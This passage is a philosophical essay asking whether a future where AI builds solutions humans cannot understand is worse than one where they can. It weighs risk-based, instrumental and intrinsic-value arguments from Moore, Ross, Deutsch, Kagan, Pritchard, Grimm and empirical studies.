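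London accepts that engineers should explain their bridges, because they know nearly everything that makes a bridge stand or fall. Doctors know much less about the body, so he thinks they should test an AI system thoroughly on a specific task and use it only for that. In his view, the pneumonia network was right about who was likely to die under normal hospital care, but it would have been a mistake to use it to decide who needed that care. This is a good answer, but somebody had to know about the intensive care to see that these were different questions.

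Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, reply that doctors can demand both thorough tests and explanations. Clinical trials are slow and expensive, go out of date, and often enrol patients who differ from those in ordinary clinics. If developers could see that a system relied on something medically implausible, they could discard it before running a trial. Cinà and colleagues also find the comparison with drugs weak. Anyone can swallow a pill, but hospitals let only trained specialists operate X-ray machines, because someone has to know how the machines can fail.

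They show that explanation is a useful addition to testing. But London seems right about trusting the tests when the two conflict. The surgeons in his example had a plausible but false explanation of the disease, and treatment based on it harmed their patients. They thought they understood the disease, and it took a trial to show that they didn't.

### When waiting costs lives

Suppose an AI system finds a cure for a disease that kills a thousand people a week, and explaining it would take two years. If doctors waited for the explanation, more than 100,000 people would die. Heidari and Mohseni consider the broader objection that if AI could find cures sooner, any insistence on human-led research would lead to avoidable deaths. The objector accepts that individuals may study whatever they like, but says nobody should fund slower science for the sake of understanding.

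They give four replies. First, their proposal covers what scientists may record as understood, and leaves society free to use a treatment that has worked in trials while research into the explanation continues. Second, they argue that using what nobody understands also does harm, because people become less able to foresee, contest and correct the consequences. Third, in the extreme case, humanity's survival depends on being able to rebuild or replace the systems it relies on. Finally, they concede that when the need is extremely urgent, speed may matter more than understanding, even in how scientists do the research.

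The first reply defeats the simplest form of the objection, because nobody has to wait for the cure. The next two largely repeat the risk-based case, although contesting consequences is also part of how a society governs itself. Understanding still costs money, and Heidari and Mohseni admit that money spent explaining a cure that already works can't be spent on finding another. They think the value of understanding justifies this. That is easy to accept if the systems are dangerous, but if they are safe, the value of understanding in itself and its part in self-government have to justify much more of the expense. This may not persuade a patient whose disease has no cure yet.

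Under this concession, scientists may skip the work of understanding only when the stakes are exceptional, when the people affected or their legitimate representatives have decided on it democratically, and when everyone can see that the work was skipped. The results then get priority for later explanation. Humans still decide which questions to pursue and what the answers mean for them.

Heidari and Mohseni propose two labels to keep track of what remains unexplained. A *verified* finding has passed checks the scientific community accepts, such as replication or a formal proof. An *understood* finding has passed those checks, and members of the community can also explain, defend and contest it. A paper that reports a result found by AI would have to state whether any human can explain the result. A later paper that relied on an unexplained result would have to say so too, or readers might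 assume that somebody understood the whole argument.

Drug companies in the United States already do something similar. A federal rule in the eCFR, the government's online collection of regulations, requires them to disclose on the label if nobody knows how a drug works. Such a label is cheap and delays no one's treatment. The research that would make it unnecessary still needs funding, so Heidari and Mohseni also want funders to support explanatory work, starting with findings whose failure would be expensive or hard to reverse, those that many other results depend on, and those that affect people's control over the direction of research.

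### If the systems really are safe

The comparison between the two futures assumes that the systems are reliable and benevolent, and will stay that way. Taken strictly, this assumption removes all the dangers described so far. There are no serious hidden errors to find, and no solution will stop working without a replacement. The systems pursue human goals, so nobody needs to check whether they are pursuing different ones.

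The stipulation has to cover the whole collection of solutions, because solutions that are each perfectly reliable alone could still fail in combination, as the two booksellers' pricing rules did. It also has to require that the AI, or something equally good, is always available. Otherwise the argument about repair and replacement still applies, since even a system that never makes a mistake might be withdrawn.

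Heidari and Mohseni are a little more cautious. They say that the practical reasons for human understanding would weigh less if people made AI systems pursue human ends and could verify that they had. Verification matters because people living in such a future would need grounds for believing it is safe, whereas someone imagining it can simply declare it so.

A good track record gives people some grounds for trusting a system they don't understand, but for rare faults the record has to be very long. Suppose they want to show that the opaque system in the worked example has a fault in fewer than 1.7% of years. If the true figure were exactly 1.7%, the system would still have nearly a one-in-five chance of running for a hundred years without a fault. That chance would fall below 5% only after about 180 years. Running 180 copies for one year would be quicker, but the copies would share the same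 flaws, and that year might not include the drought or war that exposes them.

So the possibility of hidden errors or changing conditions still gives people reason to want more evidence than a clean record. They can get it from an explanation, but also by testing a system under artificial extremes or having a small, trusted program check a proof. Someone has to understand the test or the checker but, as with AlphaFold2, no one has to understand what is being tested or checked. The need for evidence therefore supports having people who understand how to test things, and a future in which no human understands AI-built solutions can have plenty of them.

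Grounds for believing that a system is benevolent are harder to find. No test comparable to a biopsy can show that an economic plan serves the right ends, and a system that served the wrong ones could do well on every measure people had thought of. The argument about human ends is therefore the hardest of the risk arguments to answer, and in practice it is a good reason to be wary of plans that no economist can explain. To test whether understanding has final value, we have to assume that people in both futures have equally good grounds for trust, however they came by them. That is a lot to assume, but it isn't contradictory.

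### Benefits that have nothing to do with safety

Understanding is also useful when nothing goes wrong. Learning how aspirin works gave researchers new ideas for painkillers. Doctors now seldom prescribe digitalis, an old heart drug, but Belmaker notes that scientists learned how the body regulates the heart by studying how the drug affects heart cells. Robbins suggests that if a program recognised skin cancer from a feature that no dermatologist had thought relevant, researchers who identified the feature could investigate it and might come to understand the disease better. Scientists who understand a theory can also draw analogies from it, connect it with work in other fields, and explain it to people outside their own.

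Understanding may also help people discover new things to want. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* cites a software developer who argues that understanding a growing program helps people think of what to build next, even when they have less need to check the AI's work. Similarly, someone who understands where different careers lead may change her mind about which one she wants.

All of these benefits are instrumental, so they have to be equal in the two futures. AI systems in the incomprehensible future must find the better painkiller as soon as it would be found in the other. New aims are harder to match. An AI system could suggest the same program or career and describe what choosing it would be like, which would be enough for most decisions. But some aims make sense only to a person who already understands something. Nobody can set out to simplify a proof that she can't follow. If such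 an aim is worth having only because it leads to something else, the incomprehensible future can supply that directly. If it is worth having for its own sake, it isn't an instrumental benefit, and a defender of understanding may be able to appeal to it.

Understanding also brings the pleasure of insight, which many scientists would give as their reason for doing science. This pleasure is easier to get without understanding than new aims are, because people can enjoy a mistaken insight, as Newton may have enjoyed his faulty argument about the dice.

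## Whether comparing two worlds can isolate the value of understanding

A reader who grants that the two futures are equally safe, inventive and enjoyable, but still prefers the comprehensible one, might conclude that she values understanding for its own sake. Philosophers have drawn conclusions about value from such comparisons for more than a century, but the comparisons are easy to misinterpret.

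### Moore's test and Ross's two universes

In *Principia Ethica*, the Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore (1903) proposed a test for whether something is good in itself. The test is to imagine it existing alone, without its usual effects or surroundings, and ask whether its existence would still be good. Money fails, since a universe containing only banknotes would be worthless. Moore wanted the test to stop people from mistaking what is necessary for what is good in itself. He didn't think it could prove anything, because he believed no evidence can settle what is good in itself. He thought people could only get the question clearly in mind and then judge.

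Moore also compared whole worlds. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick had written that nobody would think it rational to produce beauty that no human being could ever contemplate. Moore replied by imagining two worlds that nobody will ever see, one with mountains, sunsets and stars in perfect proportion, and the other a single heap of filth. He thought it better that the beautiful one should exist. Many readers disagree, and Moore himself backed away from this judgment in his later book *Ethics* (1912), where he held that nothing could be good in itself unless it contained some feeling.

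W. D. Ross (1930) used the same kind of comparison for understanding in chapter 5 of *The Right and the Good*. He imagines two universes with equal virtue, equal pleasure, and the same share of the pleasure going to virtuous people, but in one of them people understand the laws of nature far better. Ross thinks nobody could doubt that this universe is better. He gives no further argument, because he holds that the only sound way to draw up a list of goods is to reflect directly on what we really think.

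Ross's universes resemble the two futures, but the knowledge missing from the incomprehensible future may be of a kind he values less. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010) explains that he ranks knowledge of general principles above knowledge of isolated facts, and thinks a principle is worth more the more it explains. Knowing a law of physics would therefore rank well above knowing why a kidney patient has to wait a week for her third drug. People in the incomprehensible future might know a lot of physics and still be unable to say how their power station works. Someone could agree with Ross about his universes and still think that these people lack very little.

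According to a note in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ross thinks knowledge is better than pleasure only when it at least partly fulfils a desire for knowledge, a desire he counts as a virtue. His two universes are equal in virtue, so it is simplest to imagine that people in both are equally eager to understand the world, but more of them succeed in one. The incomprehensible future would then contain many people like the woman at the clinic, who want an explanation and never get one.

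Moore's view of knowledge seems opposed to Ross's, since he wrote that it has "little or no value by itself", but he also called it an essential part of the greatest goods, which for him were the enjoyment of beauty and affection between people. In one of his examples, a man hears every note of Beethoven's Fifth Symphony but none of the melodic or harmonic relations between them. However strongly the man feels, he has missed what is beautiful in it. In another, a person spends eternity enjoying magnificent scenery and admirable friends, all of them unreal. Moore makes the illusion complete and permanent so that the false beliefs can never lead to disappointment. He still thinks it would be much better if the scenery and the friends existed, partly because the person's beliefs would then be true.

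Moore and Ross can both be right. Suppose that enjoying an imaginary landscape, under the illusion that it is real, is worth 5, and that a true belief about a landscape, without any enjoyment, is worth nothing. Enjoying a real landscape and knowing that it is real might still be worth 12. Moore looks at the true belief alone and finds no value in it. Ross compares two universes that are both full of enjoyment, and finds that adding the true belief raises the value by 7.

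So Ross's comparison could show that understanding improves a world that already has other good things, without showing that understanding would be good by itself. That is enough for comparing the two futures, since both are full of other good things. Understanding could also matter as part of something good, as the harmony is part of the symphony, even if it is neither good by itself nor a means to something good. If Moore is right, a mathematician who admires a theorem without seeing why it holds would probably lose more than a shopper who can't explain how the shelves get filled.

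Moore's eternal dreamer is less relevant than he seems, because he has false beliefs, whereas people in the incomprehensible future know that their medicines work and that nobody can explain them. One can pity the dreamer for being deceived and still think that those people lack nothing important.

### Two oracles

In "The Theory of Everything", the first chapter of *The Fabric of Reality* (1997), the physicist David Deutsch imagines that an alien scientist gives humanity an oracle that predicts the outcome of any possible experiment but explains nothing. He uses the oracle to challenge instrumentalism, the view that scientific theories are only instruments for making predictions. If that view were true, he argues, people with the oracle would have no further use for theories, except as entertainment.

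But suppose they want a spaceship. They can describe a design to the oracle and learn that it will explode on take-off. The oracle can't tell them how to prevent the explosion and couldn't have produced the design, so they still have to understand how the ship is supposed to work. Deutsch points out that people already have an oracle of this kind, the physical world. Anyone who carries out an experiment learns its result but still has to find the explanation.

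Deutsch's oracle argument is about usefulness, and it depends on the oracle being able only to predict. The AI systems in the two futures can also design the ship and fix the fault. Deutsch nearly concedes the point for weather forecasting, where he says people might be almost as satisfied with prediction alone if it were complete and perfect. In the incomprehensible future, the same is true of medicine and engineering. Deutsch thinks the real purpose of science is to explain the world, but he doesn't use the oracle to argue that explanation would still matter if nobody needed it.

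Heidari and Mohseni imagine an oracle that can supply the vaccine itself, so Deutsch's practical argument doesn't apply to it. They use the oracle to ask whether humans would still have a reason to do science if machines did it better. They assume that AI is more accurate, less biased and more efficient than human researchers, but not that it acts on human values.

This suits their purpose, since they give several reasons for human science. But it makes their oracle a poor test of any single reason, because a reader who feels uneasy about the oracle can't tell from her unease alone which reason explains it.

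Any oracle that answers every question also raises a puzzle, because someone could ask it why the vaccine works. People would have their explanation if they could follow the answer, and if the oracle refused to give one, the complaint would be about secrecy. So the oracle must be unable to explain, or its explanations must be beyond the people who ask. Even then, scientists could ask it thousands of what-if questions and try to work out the explanation from the answers, as they have always done with nature. The future would stay incomprehensible only if they failed or nobody tried.

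### Supposing the risk away

A philosopher can declare that nothing will ever go wrong in either future, but a reader may be unable to believe it, because everyone has seen complicated systems fail. If she still half-expects a disaster, she will prefer the future in which somebody could fix the problem, though she may sincerely report that she is thinking only about understanding.

A very small doubt is enough to cause this. Suppose the reader can't dismiss a one-in-a-thousand chance of collapse, and a collapse would be 10,000 times as bad as a lack of understanding. Her fear of collapse then counts ten times as much in her judgment as understanding does.

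One remedy is to compare two civilisations that ended peacefully a thousand years ago, with complete records and no failures in either. People in the first understood the solutions they lived by, while nobody in the second did. Was the first civilisation better? Their whole history is known, so there is nothing left to fear. Anyone who no longer prefers the first was probably worried about safety. A preference that remains, though it may well be weaker, needs some other explanation.

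### Whether the preference is a habit

A reader might also set the risk aside completely and still prefer understanding out of habit. People who understood fire, floods and disease did better than those who didn't, and parents and schools have long praised understanding. Similarly, a miser first wants money for what it can buy and later wants it for itself, but we don't conclude from this that money is good in itself.

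Sidgwick made a version of this argument in a passage that Moore quotes. He observed that people honour science roughly in proportion to its usefulness, and are most impressed by knowledge once it has proved fruitful. He thought they also respect research with no obvious use because such research has often turned out to be useful later, and because curiosity gives the researcher an innocent pleasure. He added that when people seriously dispute whether a kind of research should go ahead, as they did over experiments on live animals in his day, both sides generally argue about its benefits.

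Moore answered that this agreement between usefulness and common opinion holds only when people judge things as means. That seems fair, since a government deciding what to fund has good reason to ask about benefits, and we can infer little from its answer about what voters would think if the benefits were equal.

The habit explanation would also cast doubt on values other than understanding. Friendship is useful, since people who formed alliances did better than people who didn't, and the dislike of pain is useful because it keeps people from burning themselves. If a useful origin were enough to discredit a judgment about value, a hedonist would have to give up the belief that pain is bad. She can reply with some force that she feels the badness of pain directly, without needing an imaginary comparison. But the origin of a preference can't by itself settle whether the preference is mistaken.

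Cases where the two explanations predict different things would help decide between them. Ross's ranking of general principles above isolated facts doesn't help, because general principles are usually more useful too. Black holes and dinosaurs are better examples. Many people want to understand them although the knowledge will never do them any practical good, and they seem to want this at least as much as they want to understand their boilers. Sidgwick would say that they enjoy it. Answering him would require finding people who still want to understand something when they are offered an equal amount of some other enjoyment.

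### The additive fallacy

Suppose a reader judges, without being swayed by fear or habit, that the comprehensible future is better by some amount. If she then concludes that understanding is worth that much everywhere, including in the present world, she makes the mistake that the philosopher Shelly Kagan named in *The additive fallacy* (1988).

Kagan was criticising arguments that vary one factor between two cases and then generalise from the result. In the best-known example, from the philosopher James Rachels, one man drowns his young cousin, while another goes to drown his cousin, finds the boy already drowning and watches him die. The two men seem equally bad. Rachels concluded that the difference between killing and letting die doesn't matter in itself, so a doctor who ends a patient's life can't be worse than one who lets the patient die merely because of that difference. Kagan objected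 that such arguments assume each factor adds the same amount in every case. Whether someone kills or lets die might not matter in the cousin cases but still matter in the doctor's.

Brown (2020), in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, uses a view of Kant's to show how a factor's contribution to value can vary. On this view, it is better that good people are happy and that vicious people are unhappy. With invented numbers, happiness might raise the value of a good person's life from 4 to 10 and lower that of a vicious person's life from −2 to −6. Someone who looked only at good people would wrongly conclude that happiness always adds 6, when it reduces the value of a vicious person's life by 4.

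Understanding might behave the same way. Insight into how things work could be worth a lot in a rich and peaceful future where people have plenty of time, but almost nothing in a famine until people had eaten. But if part of the dignity of understanding comes from knowingly facing real dangers, removing every danger could also remove some of its value. A reader who found no difference between two perfectly safe futures would then have learned little about the value of understanding in a dangerous one.

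This also affects the simple sum at the start, in which the comprehensible future is worth R + U and the incomprehensible one is worth R. U can name the difference in value between these two futures, but we can't safely treat it as a fixed amount to add to or subtract from the value of any other world.

Brown thinks Kagan's objection defeats only a naive kind of addition, which counts the same thing twice when parts overlap. He shows that, under a more careful definition, the values of parts can add up and still allow almost any ranking of the wholes, including Kant's. He also distinguishes things that can exist independently, such as a bicycle pedal, from things that can't, such as redness, since nothing can be red without being some particular shade of red. Brown argues that the value we assign to dependent parts hardly matters, since only the wholes can ever be real.

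Understanding seems to be of the dependent kind, because somebody has to understand something. This makes Moore's test hard to apply, since nobody can picture understanding existing alone. It isn't a problem for Ross's comparison of universes or for the comparison of the two futures, because both compare whole worlds. A reader can judge one future better than the other without knowing what understanding would be worth on its own, as long as she doesn't apply that judgment to worlds that differ in other ways.

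### Changing one thing at a time

The two futures still differ in several ways. In the comprehensible one, people have true explanations, could look up the details, and belong to a species that has worked things out. Comparing more closely matched pairs of worlds can separate these differences.

Suppose doctors in two clinics tell patients why the third drug has to wait. The doctors are equally confident and the patients equally satisfied. The explanation is correct in one clinic. In the other it is wrong, because it comes from an old textbook whose author made an honest mistake, but the AI system's instructions ensure that no doctor acts on the error. Someone who thinks the two clinics are equally good cares only about the feeling of understanding.

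Most people would probably prefer the clinic with the correct explanation, but that might be because they dislike error, as with Moore's dreamer. So the comparison needs another clinic, where the doctors admit that they have no explanation and everyone is just as content. If this clinic seems as good as the one with the correct explanation, people were objecting to false belief. If it seems worse, the missing explanation itself must matter. The second result is more important for comparing the two futures, because nobody in the incomprehensible future has to believe anything false.

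In two other worlds, nobody understands any of the solutions. In the first, AI systems have filed a clear explanation of each solution in a library. A trained person could master any of these explanations in a month, but nobody has ever opened one. In the second, the explanations are too complex for any human to follow. The two worlds don't differ in how much people understand, so anyone who prefers the first must value something else. This is most likely the freedom to find out, which Weber thought his streetcar passengers had.

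We can also use the library to test how many people need to understand. Suppose one retired engineer reads the file on the power station and tells nobody. If that makes her world noticeably better, and a second reader adds much less, then what matters is that someone understands. If each new reader adds about as much as the last, the value belongs to individual lives. In that case, the comprehensible future has less of an advantage than it appears to, because most people in it understand very few of the solutions.

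In two further worlds, nobody understands the solutions for the first fifty years. Researchers in one world then work everything out, while those in the other never do. Nobody can tell in advance which world they are in, so hope and ambition are equal in both. A woman who lives and dies within the fifty years has exactly the same life in either. If her world still seems better when the explanations arrive after her death, the value can't lie in how her life goes from day to day. It would have to lie in humanity's history as a whole, or in later success giving a point to earlier efforts.

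The order of events might also matter. One could compare two worlds that each last a century and have understanding for fifty years, where one gains it halfway through and the other loses it. A strong preference for the world that gains it would suggest that people are reacting to decline, which is unpleasant to contemplate whatever is declining. Anyone who imagines the present world becoming incomprehensible is imagining a decline.

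### The Riemann proof as a natural case

These worlds are all imaginary, but the AI-generated proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a real case in which correctness is settled and understanding is largely missing. It is also unusually free of risk, because a theorem is true even if nobody understands it, whereas a power station that nobody understands might explode. Mathematicians have still put a great deal of work into explaining the proof, and some regret that it came without an explanation, though few of them can be worried that it contains an error.

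That is some evidence that people want understanding even when certainty is available. But several other things could explain their reaction.

Mathematicians earn their reputations by proving theorems, and an AI system did much of this one, so they may be mourning credit that no human can now win alone. Young number theorists may also worry about who will pay them if machines can settle the great problems. The explanation might also be useful, because the ideas in a proof often help to solve other problems. And people become mathematicians partly because they love understanding things. Heidari and Mohseni note that mathematicians have long held that the point of proof is human understanding rather than certifying theorems. Mathematicians' reaction may therefore reflect the values of their profession more than those of people in general.

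Small changes to the case can remove some of these. If a human recluse had written the same millions of lines by hand and died without explaining them, a human would have the credit and no machine would threaten anyone's job. If mathematicians would regret the missing explanation just as much, credit and careers are not the main cause of their regret. The four-colour theorem is a real case that partly fits. Two humans received the credit in 1976, but many mathematicians were still disappointed with a proof that left so much to a computer's search through cases. However, some of that disappointment was about whether to trust the computer, and the Riemann proof has far better checks.

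Another example is a retired number theorist with no career to protect and no more theorems to prove. She accepts that the Riemann hypothesis is true, but she would still like to know why before she dies. Her wish is easy to believe and doesn't seem confused. A hedonist could still say that she is looking forward to the pleasure of finding out. Answering the hedonist would require offering the number theorist the same pleasure from a convincing but mistaken explanation, and it's hard to imagine her accepting.

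### How people judge such cases

Philosophers often write as if everyone shared their judgments about imaginary cases. Psychologists and experimental philosophers have tested a few of these judgments, mostly using a thought experiment from Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Nozick imagined a machine that could give a person any experiences she wanted while she floated in a tank, believing it was all real. He thought most people would refuse to plug in for life, and that this showed they cared about more than how their lives felt.

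The philosopher Felipe De Brigard suspected that people simply prefer the life they already have. In a 2010 study, he reversed the story and asked students to imagine learning that they had been in such a machine all along by mistake. They then chose whether to stay connected or return to reality. About two dozen students read each of three versions. When real life meant a maximum-security prison, 87% chose to stay in the machine. When it meant being a multimillionaire artist in Monaco, 50% did, and when he told them nothing about their real lives, 46% did.

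If people cared about reality above everything else, nearly all the students should have left. We might expect more to leave for Monaco than for an unknown life if they cared only about pleasant experiences. The results suggest that attachment to a familiar life is a strong influence but not the only one, since about half the students were willing to leave everything they knew for a reality they had been told nothing about. The groups were small, and some students may have wanted to stay with family and friends, even simulated ones.

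In a 2014 study, Dan Weijers tried to remove familiarity more completely. Of the people given a version of Nozick's original story, 84% chose reality. Others read about a stranger who had unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half outside it, with most of his happiest moments inside, and 55% of them said he should choose the machine. The second story changed more than familiarity, because people were now advising someone else. Still, the size of the shift is a reason to be wary of relying on a quick reaction to a single case.

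Readers comparing the two futures may have a similar bias. They live in a world where experts understand many of the things people rely on, so the incomprehensible future sounds unfamiliar. We can use De Brigard's trick here too. Suppose you learn that nobody has ever understood the power grid or the medicines you grew up with, and that the experts you trusted were passing on what an AI system told them. Everything will keep working. You could move to a society where people do understand such things, but you would have to leave the one you know. If you would be tempted to move, a preference for the familiar can't be your only motive.

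In 2022, Anne-Marie Nussberger and colleagues reported seven studies, with 2,475 participants, on attitudes to AI systems that nobody can explain. People said it was important for AI decisions to be explainable in a wide range of uses, regardless of how accurate the system was. They thought it mattered more when the stakes were high or the system was sharing out something scarce. But when they had to trade explainability against accuracy, they put accuracy first, most strongly in those same situations.

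This pattern fits an instrumental view of explanation fairly well. If people valued understanding only for its own sake, it isn't obvious why they would want it more when lives are at stake. They may want explanations to catch mistakes and unfair treatment, but prefer accuracy to explanation because accuracy prevents more harm. Still, this preference doesn't show that they place no value on explanation.

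In a British study from 2021, Sabine van der Veer and colleagues recorded people's reasons as well as their choices. They ran two citizens' juries, each with 18 members who met for five days to discuss AI systems that varied in accuracy and explainability. The jurors favoured accuracy for the two medical uses, but valued explainability at least as much as accuracy for the two uses outside medicine. Those who wanted explanations said these would help people learn and improve their prospects, and would make it easier to find and correct bias.

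These are practical benefits, and both futures have them equally. The jurors never had to choose between two equally accurate, fair and helpful systems, only one of which people understood. Their answers therefore show why people want explanations from the AI systems they might meet today, but not what the same people would want if those reasons no longer applied.

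## Arguments that understanding is good in itself

A reader who has set aside fear, habit and the pleasure of insight may still think the comprehensible future is better. She could say, as Ross did about his two universes, that anyone who thinks about it can see this. Other philosophers have tried to give reasons. These should interest even someone who already agrees, because each gives a different account of what people in the incomprehensible future lack, and so of what could make up for it.

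### Achievement

Pritchard's argument is short:

1. Anyone who understands something has achieved something with her own mind.
2. Achievements are valuable for their own sake.
3. So understanding is valuable for its own sake.

Pritchard (2010), in *Achievements, Luck and Value*, supports the claim about achievements by comparing two lives that feel exactly the same to the person living them. In one, the person has a good marriage and does well at work. In the other, the marriage rests on a lie that never comes to light, and colleagues quietly cover for the person's failings. Most people would much rather have the real successes. A critic could say that they are objecting to the deception, as with Moore's dreamer. But Pritchard also has a case that involves no deception, which Whiting (2012) quotes in *Epistemic Value and Achievement*. You are about to attempt something, and you can either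 merely succeed or succeed in a way that counts as an achievement, with no practical difference between the two. Pritchard thinks you would choose the achievement, and would be right to.

Pritchard defines an achievement as a success that someone owes to her own ability. If one gust of wind blows an archer's arrow off course and another blows it back, hitting the target is not an achievement. This definition is too broad, because it also covers ordinarily raising an arm, which nobody thinks is especially valuable. Pritchard therefore adds that the success must either take great skill, as when Tiger Woods sinks a putt that he finds easy, or overcome a serious obstacle, as when someone raises an arm that she hurt in a car accident.

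Wicked achievements are harder to deal with. Hitler seized absolute power in 1934 by having his rivals murdered, which took skill and required him to overcome obstacles. Pritchard suggests two replies. Achievements may be valuable only in general, just as tigers are fierce in general although some are tame. Or Hitler's success may have had some value as an achievement, but far too little to count against the evil. Either reply would also apply to a poisoner who understands perfectly how cyanide kills.

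The philosopher Gwen Bradford thinks that achievements have to be difficult. Bradford (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, points out that tying shoelaces is an achievement for a man with one arm, and that climbing Everest is an achievement but landing on it by helicopter is not. She argues that difficulty is good because it exercises the will, which she counts among the central human capacities. She accepts that scrubbing all your clothes on a washboard would therefore be an achievement too, but says that people usually have more valuable things to do. She adds that many people choose hobbies of this kind, such as baking bread when they could easily buy better.

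If understanding is valuable because it is difficult, some odd results follow. In *Review of Gwen Bradford*, von Kriegstein (2016) notes that Bradford measures difficulty by effort alone, so that winning Olympic gold was no more of an achievement for the swimmer Michael Phelps than swimming a mile is for a child. By the same reasoning, a student who struggles with a proof for a month gains something more valuable than one who grasps it in an afternoon, although both end up understanding it equally well. *Not Always Worth the Effort* (2019) proposes that achievements can exercise human capacities besides the will, which would give the quick student more credit.

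In a lecture at Oxford, the philosopher Hurka (2024) argued that knowledge isn't a kind of achievement, because the most valuable knowledge is often easy to get. Anyone can learn a law of physics from a book. Finding out how many blades of grass a lawn had a hundred years ago would be immensely difficult, and the answer would be worthless. He treats knowledge and achievement as separate goods. Gaining knowledge requires making the mind fit the world, while achieving something requires making the world fit a goal.

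Whiting denies that people always achieve something when they understand. He imagines walking past his lettuces, seeing slugs on them, and so understanding why the lettuces are failing, or watching his son knock over a glass and so understanding why there is milk on the floor. If Pritchard says that even this takes significant ability, he has set the standard so low that raising an arm will again count as an achievement. Or the son might come in from the garden and tell his father about the slugs, in which case any credit belongs to the son.

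Grimm suggests dividing the credit. When a fire chief explains a fire to a homeowner who can follow the explanation, the chief deserves credit for the explanation being true, and the homeowner deserves credit for grasping it. But Grimm acknowledges that a good enough teacher can earn most of the credit for the grasping as well. In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates leads a slave boy through a geometrical proof so patiently that Socrates deserves most of the credit for the boy's success. AI tutors could do the same for everyone in the comprehensible future.

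Whiting's other, deeper objection is that Pritchard may have explained why it is good to come to understand something, but not why it is good to go on understanding it. Climbing Everest is an achievement, but it doesn't follow that being on the summit is valuable. Making the world's largest rubber-band ball is also an achievement, but the ball itself is worthless. A defender could answer that a thing's history sometimes adds to its value, as with Lincoln's pen. But a mathematician who understands a theorem doesn't usually value her understanding as a reminder of how she reached it.

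People in the incomprehensible future can still climb mountains, master the violin and win at chess. If understanding were good only as an achievement, enough of these would make up for its absence, much as other enjoyments can replace the pleasure of insight. Good teaching would also make understanding less valuable, because it leaves the student less to do. That is hard to believe, and it suggests that the achievement Pritchard describes is a good that often accompanies understanding, rather than what makes understanding good.

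### Mirroring the world

Grimm prefers a different argument, which doesn't depend on how people come to understand:

1. A person who understands something has a mind that reflects how its parts depend on one another, while a person who only knows the facts reflects the facts alone.
2. It is better in itself for a mind to reflect the world more deeply.
3. So it is better in itself to understand something than only to know the facts about it.

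Grimm illustrates the difference with a dialogue that Lewis Carroll published in 1895. Achilles shows the Tortoise two premises and the conclusion that follows from them. The Tortoise accepts the premises but doesn't see why he has to accept the conclusion. He grants that if the premises are true, the conclusion must be true, so Achilles writes that in his notebook as a further premise. The Tortoise still doesn't see why he has to accept the conclusion, so Achilles adds another premise, and this goes on without end. If we think of the notebook as the Tortoise's mind, he can have any number of truths in mind about what follows from what without ever seeing that anything follows.

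In a future where no human understands the solutions AI systems build, doctors have a notebook like this. They know that patients who wait a week recover, that patients who don't wait stay ill, and that if the trials were sound, the delay matters. Everything in the notebook is true, and they can keep adding to it forever by asking the AI systems more questions.

One could object that such a notebook, like the chess database, already records how things depend on one another. The doctors may then lack only some of the abilities on Hills's list, and "reflecting the world more deeply" would just be another name for having them. Grimm could accept this, but he would then have to explain why those abilities are good apart from their uses.

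One can also ask why reflecting the world should be good at all. A thermometer reflects the temperature of a room, but Hurka, discussing reliable ways of forming beliefs, doesn't think reliable thermometers make the world much better. Grimm admits there is more reason to doubt that people value understanding in this purely intellectual way than to doubt that they value it for its practical uses. His premise may be one that some people find obvious and others do not.

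Grimm's argument requires only that understanding why a feather fell to the left is better than merely knowing that a draught caused it. He doesn't need the rash claim that any piece of understanding is better than any piece of knowledge. If God exists, knowing that would seem to matter more than understanding why the feather fell. The narrower comparison is the right one for the two futures, which differ only in whether anyone understands why the treatments work, since people in both know that the same ones do.

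### Telling from within that one understands

Zagzebski's claim that people can't understand something without understanding that they understand it also suggests an argument:

1. People who understand something can tell from within that they do.
2. It is valuable in itself to have an intellectual good that one can recognise from within.
3. So understanding has a value in itself that ordinary knowledge lacks.

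She thinks this makes understanding safer from sceptical doubt. A sceptic can always suggest that you are dreaming or that your evidence misleads you, and you can't rule that out just by thinking about it. But if your understanding consists only of what is already before your mind, you would still have it even if the sceptic were right.

Believers in astrology and black bile are the obvious counterexamples, since they were sure they understood and were wrong. Grimm reports a possible defence from the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne, which is that Zagzebski may mean only that everyone who does understand can tell. People who don't understand would then not be counterexamples, however confident they are. But someone who wants to answer a sceptic needs to know whether she understands, and she can't find out from a feeling of understanding, because people who are wrong about understanding have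 it too.

In *The Key Characteristics of Understanding and the Nature of its Value*, Gordon (2008) argues that understanding could be transparent, meaning that you can tell by reflection whether you have it, only if it didn't have to be true. If you understand that your friend crashed his car because he was speeding, then he must have been speeding, and you can't establish that by reflection. Grimm defends part of the claim that understanding is transparent by distinguishing objective understanding, which requires an accurate picture of the world, from subjective understanding, which requires only that someone grasps a picture and finds that it makes the best sense of their experience. An astrologer, for example, grasps how the planets are supposed to affect people, and he can tell that he grasps it.

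Subjective understanding might be valuable, but not because people can recognise it from within, since they can recognise a headache that way too. It would also be easy to supply in a future where no human understands AI-built solutions. The AI systems could give everyone a satisfying but false story about the immune system, and the woman at the clinic would then have everything that Zagzebski argues for. Almost nobody who regrets the missing explanation would consider this a remedy.

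### The perfection of human nature

Aristotle's *Metaphysics* begins, "All men by nature desire to know." As evidence he mentions the delight people take in their senses, above all in sight, even when they have no use for what they see. He then gives an example from medicine. Someone may have learned from experience that a certain remedy helped Callias, Socrates and many others, but a person who has mastered the art of medicine also knows the cause. Aristotle grants that experience is no worse than art in practice, and that experienced people often do better than those who have only theory. He still thinks that those who know the cause are wiser.

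According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *episteme*, the Greek word Aristotle uses elsewhere for the highest knowledge, is closer to "understanding" than to "knowledge" in the modern sense. Aristotle also observes that people began to seek this kind of knowledge out of wonder, and only once they had the necessities of life. In both imagined futures, people have those necessities far more securely than the ancient Greeks did.

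Philosophers who follow Aristotle are called perfectionists, and their argument goes roughly like this:

1. It is good in itself for people to develop and use the capacities most characteristic of human beings.
2. Reason is one of those capacities.
3. People use reason more fully when they grasp why things happen than when they know only that they happen.
4. So it is good in itself for people to understand.

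Humans are also characteristically good at waging war and holding grudges, so a capacity can't be worth developing just because it is characteristically human. According to von Kriegstein, Bradford deals with this by counting only capacities that nearly everyone exercises and that also seem worthwhile. This gives sensible results, but a perfectionist who accepts it no longer derives what is good from human nature alone and relies partly on a direct judgment about value, as Ross did.

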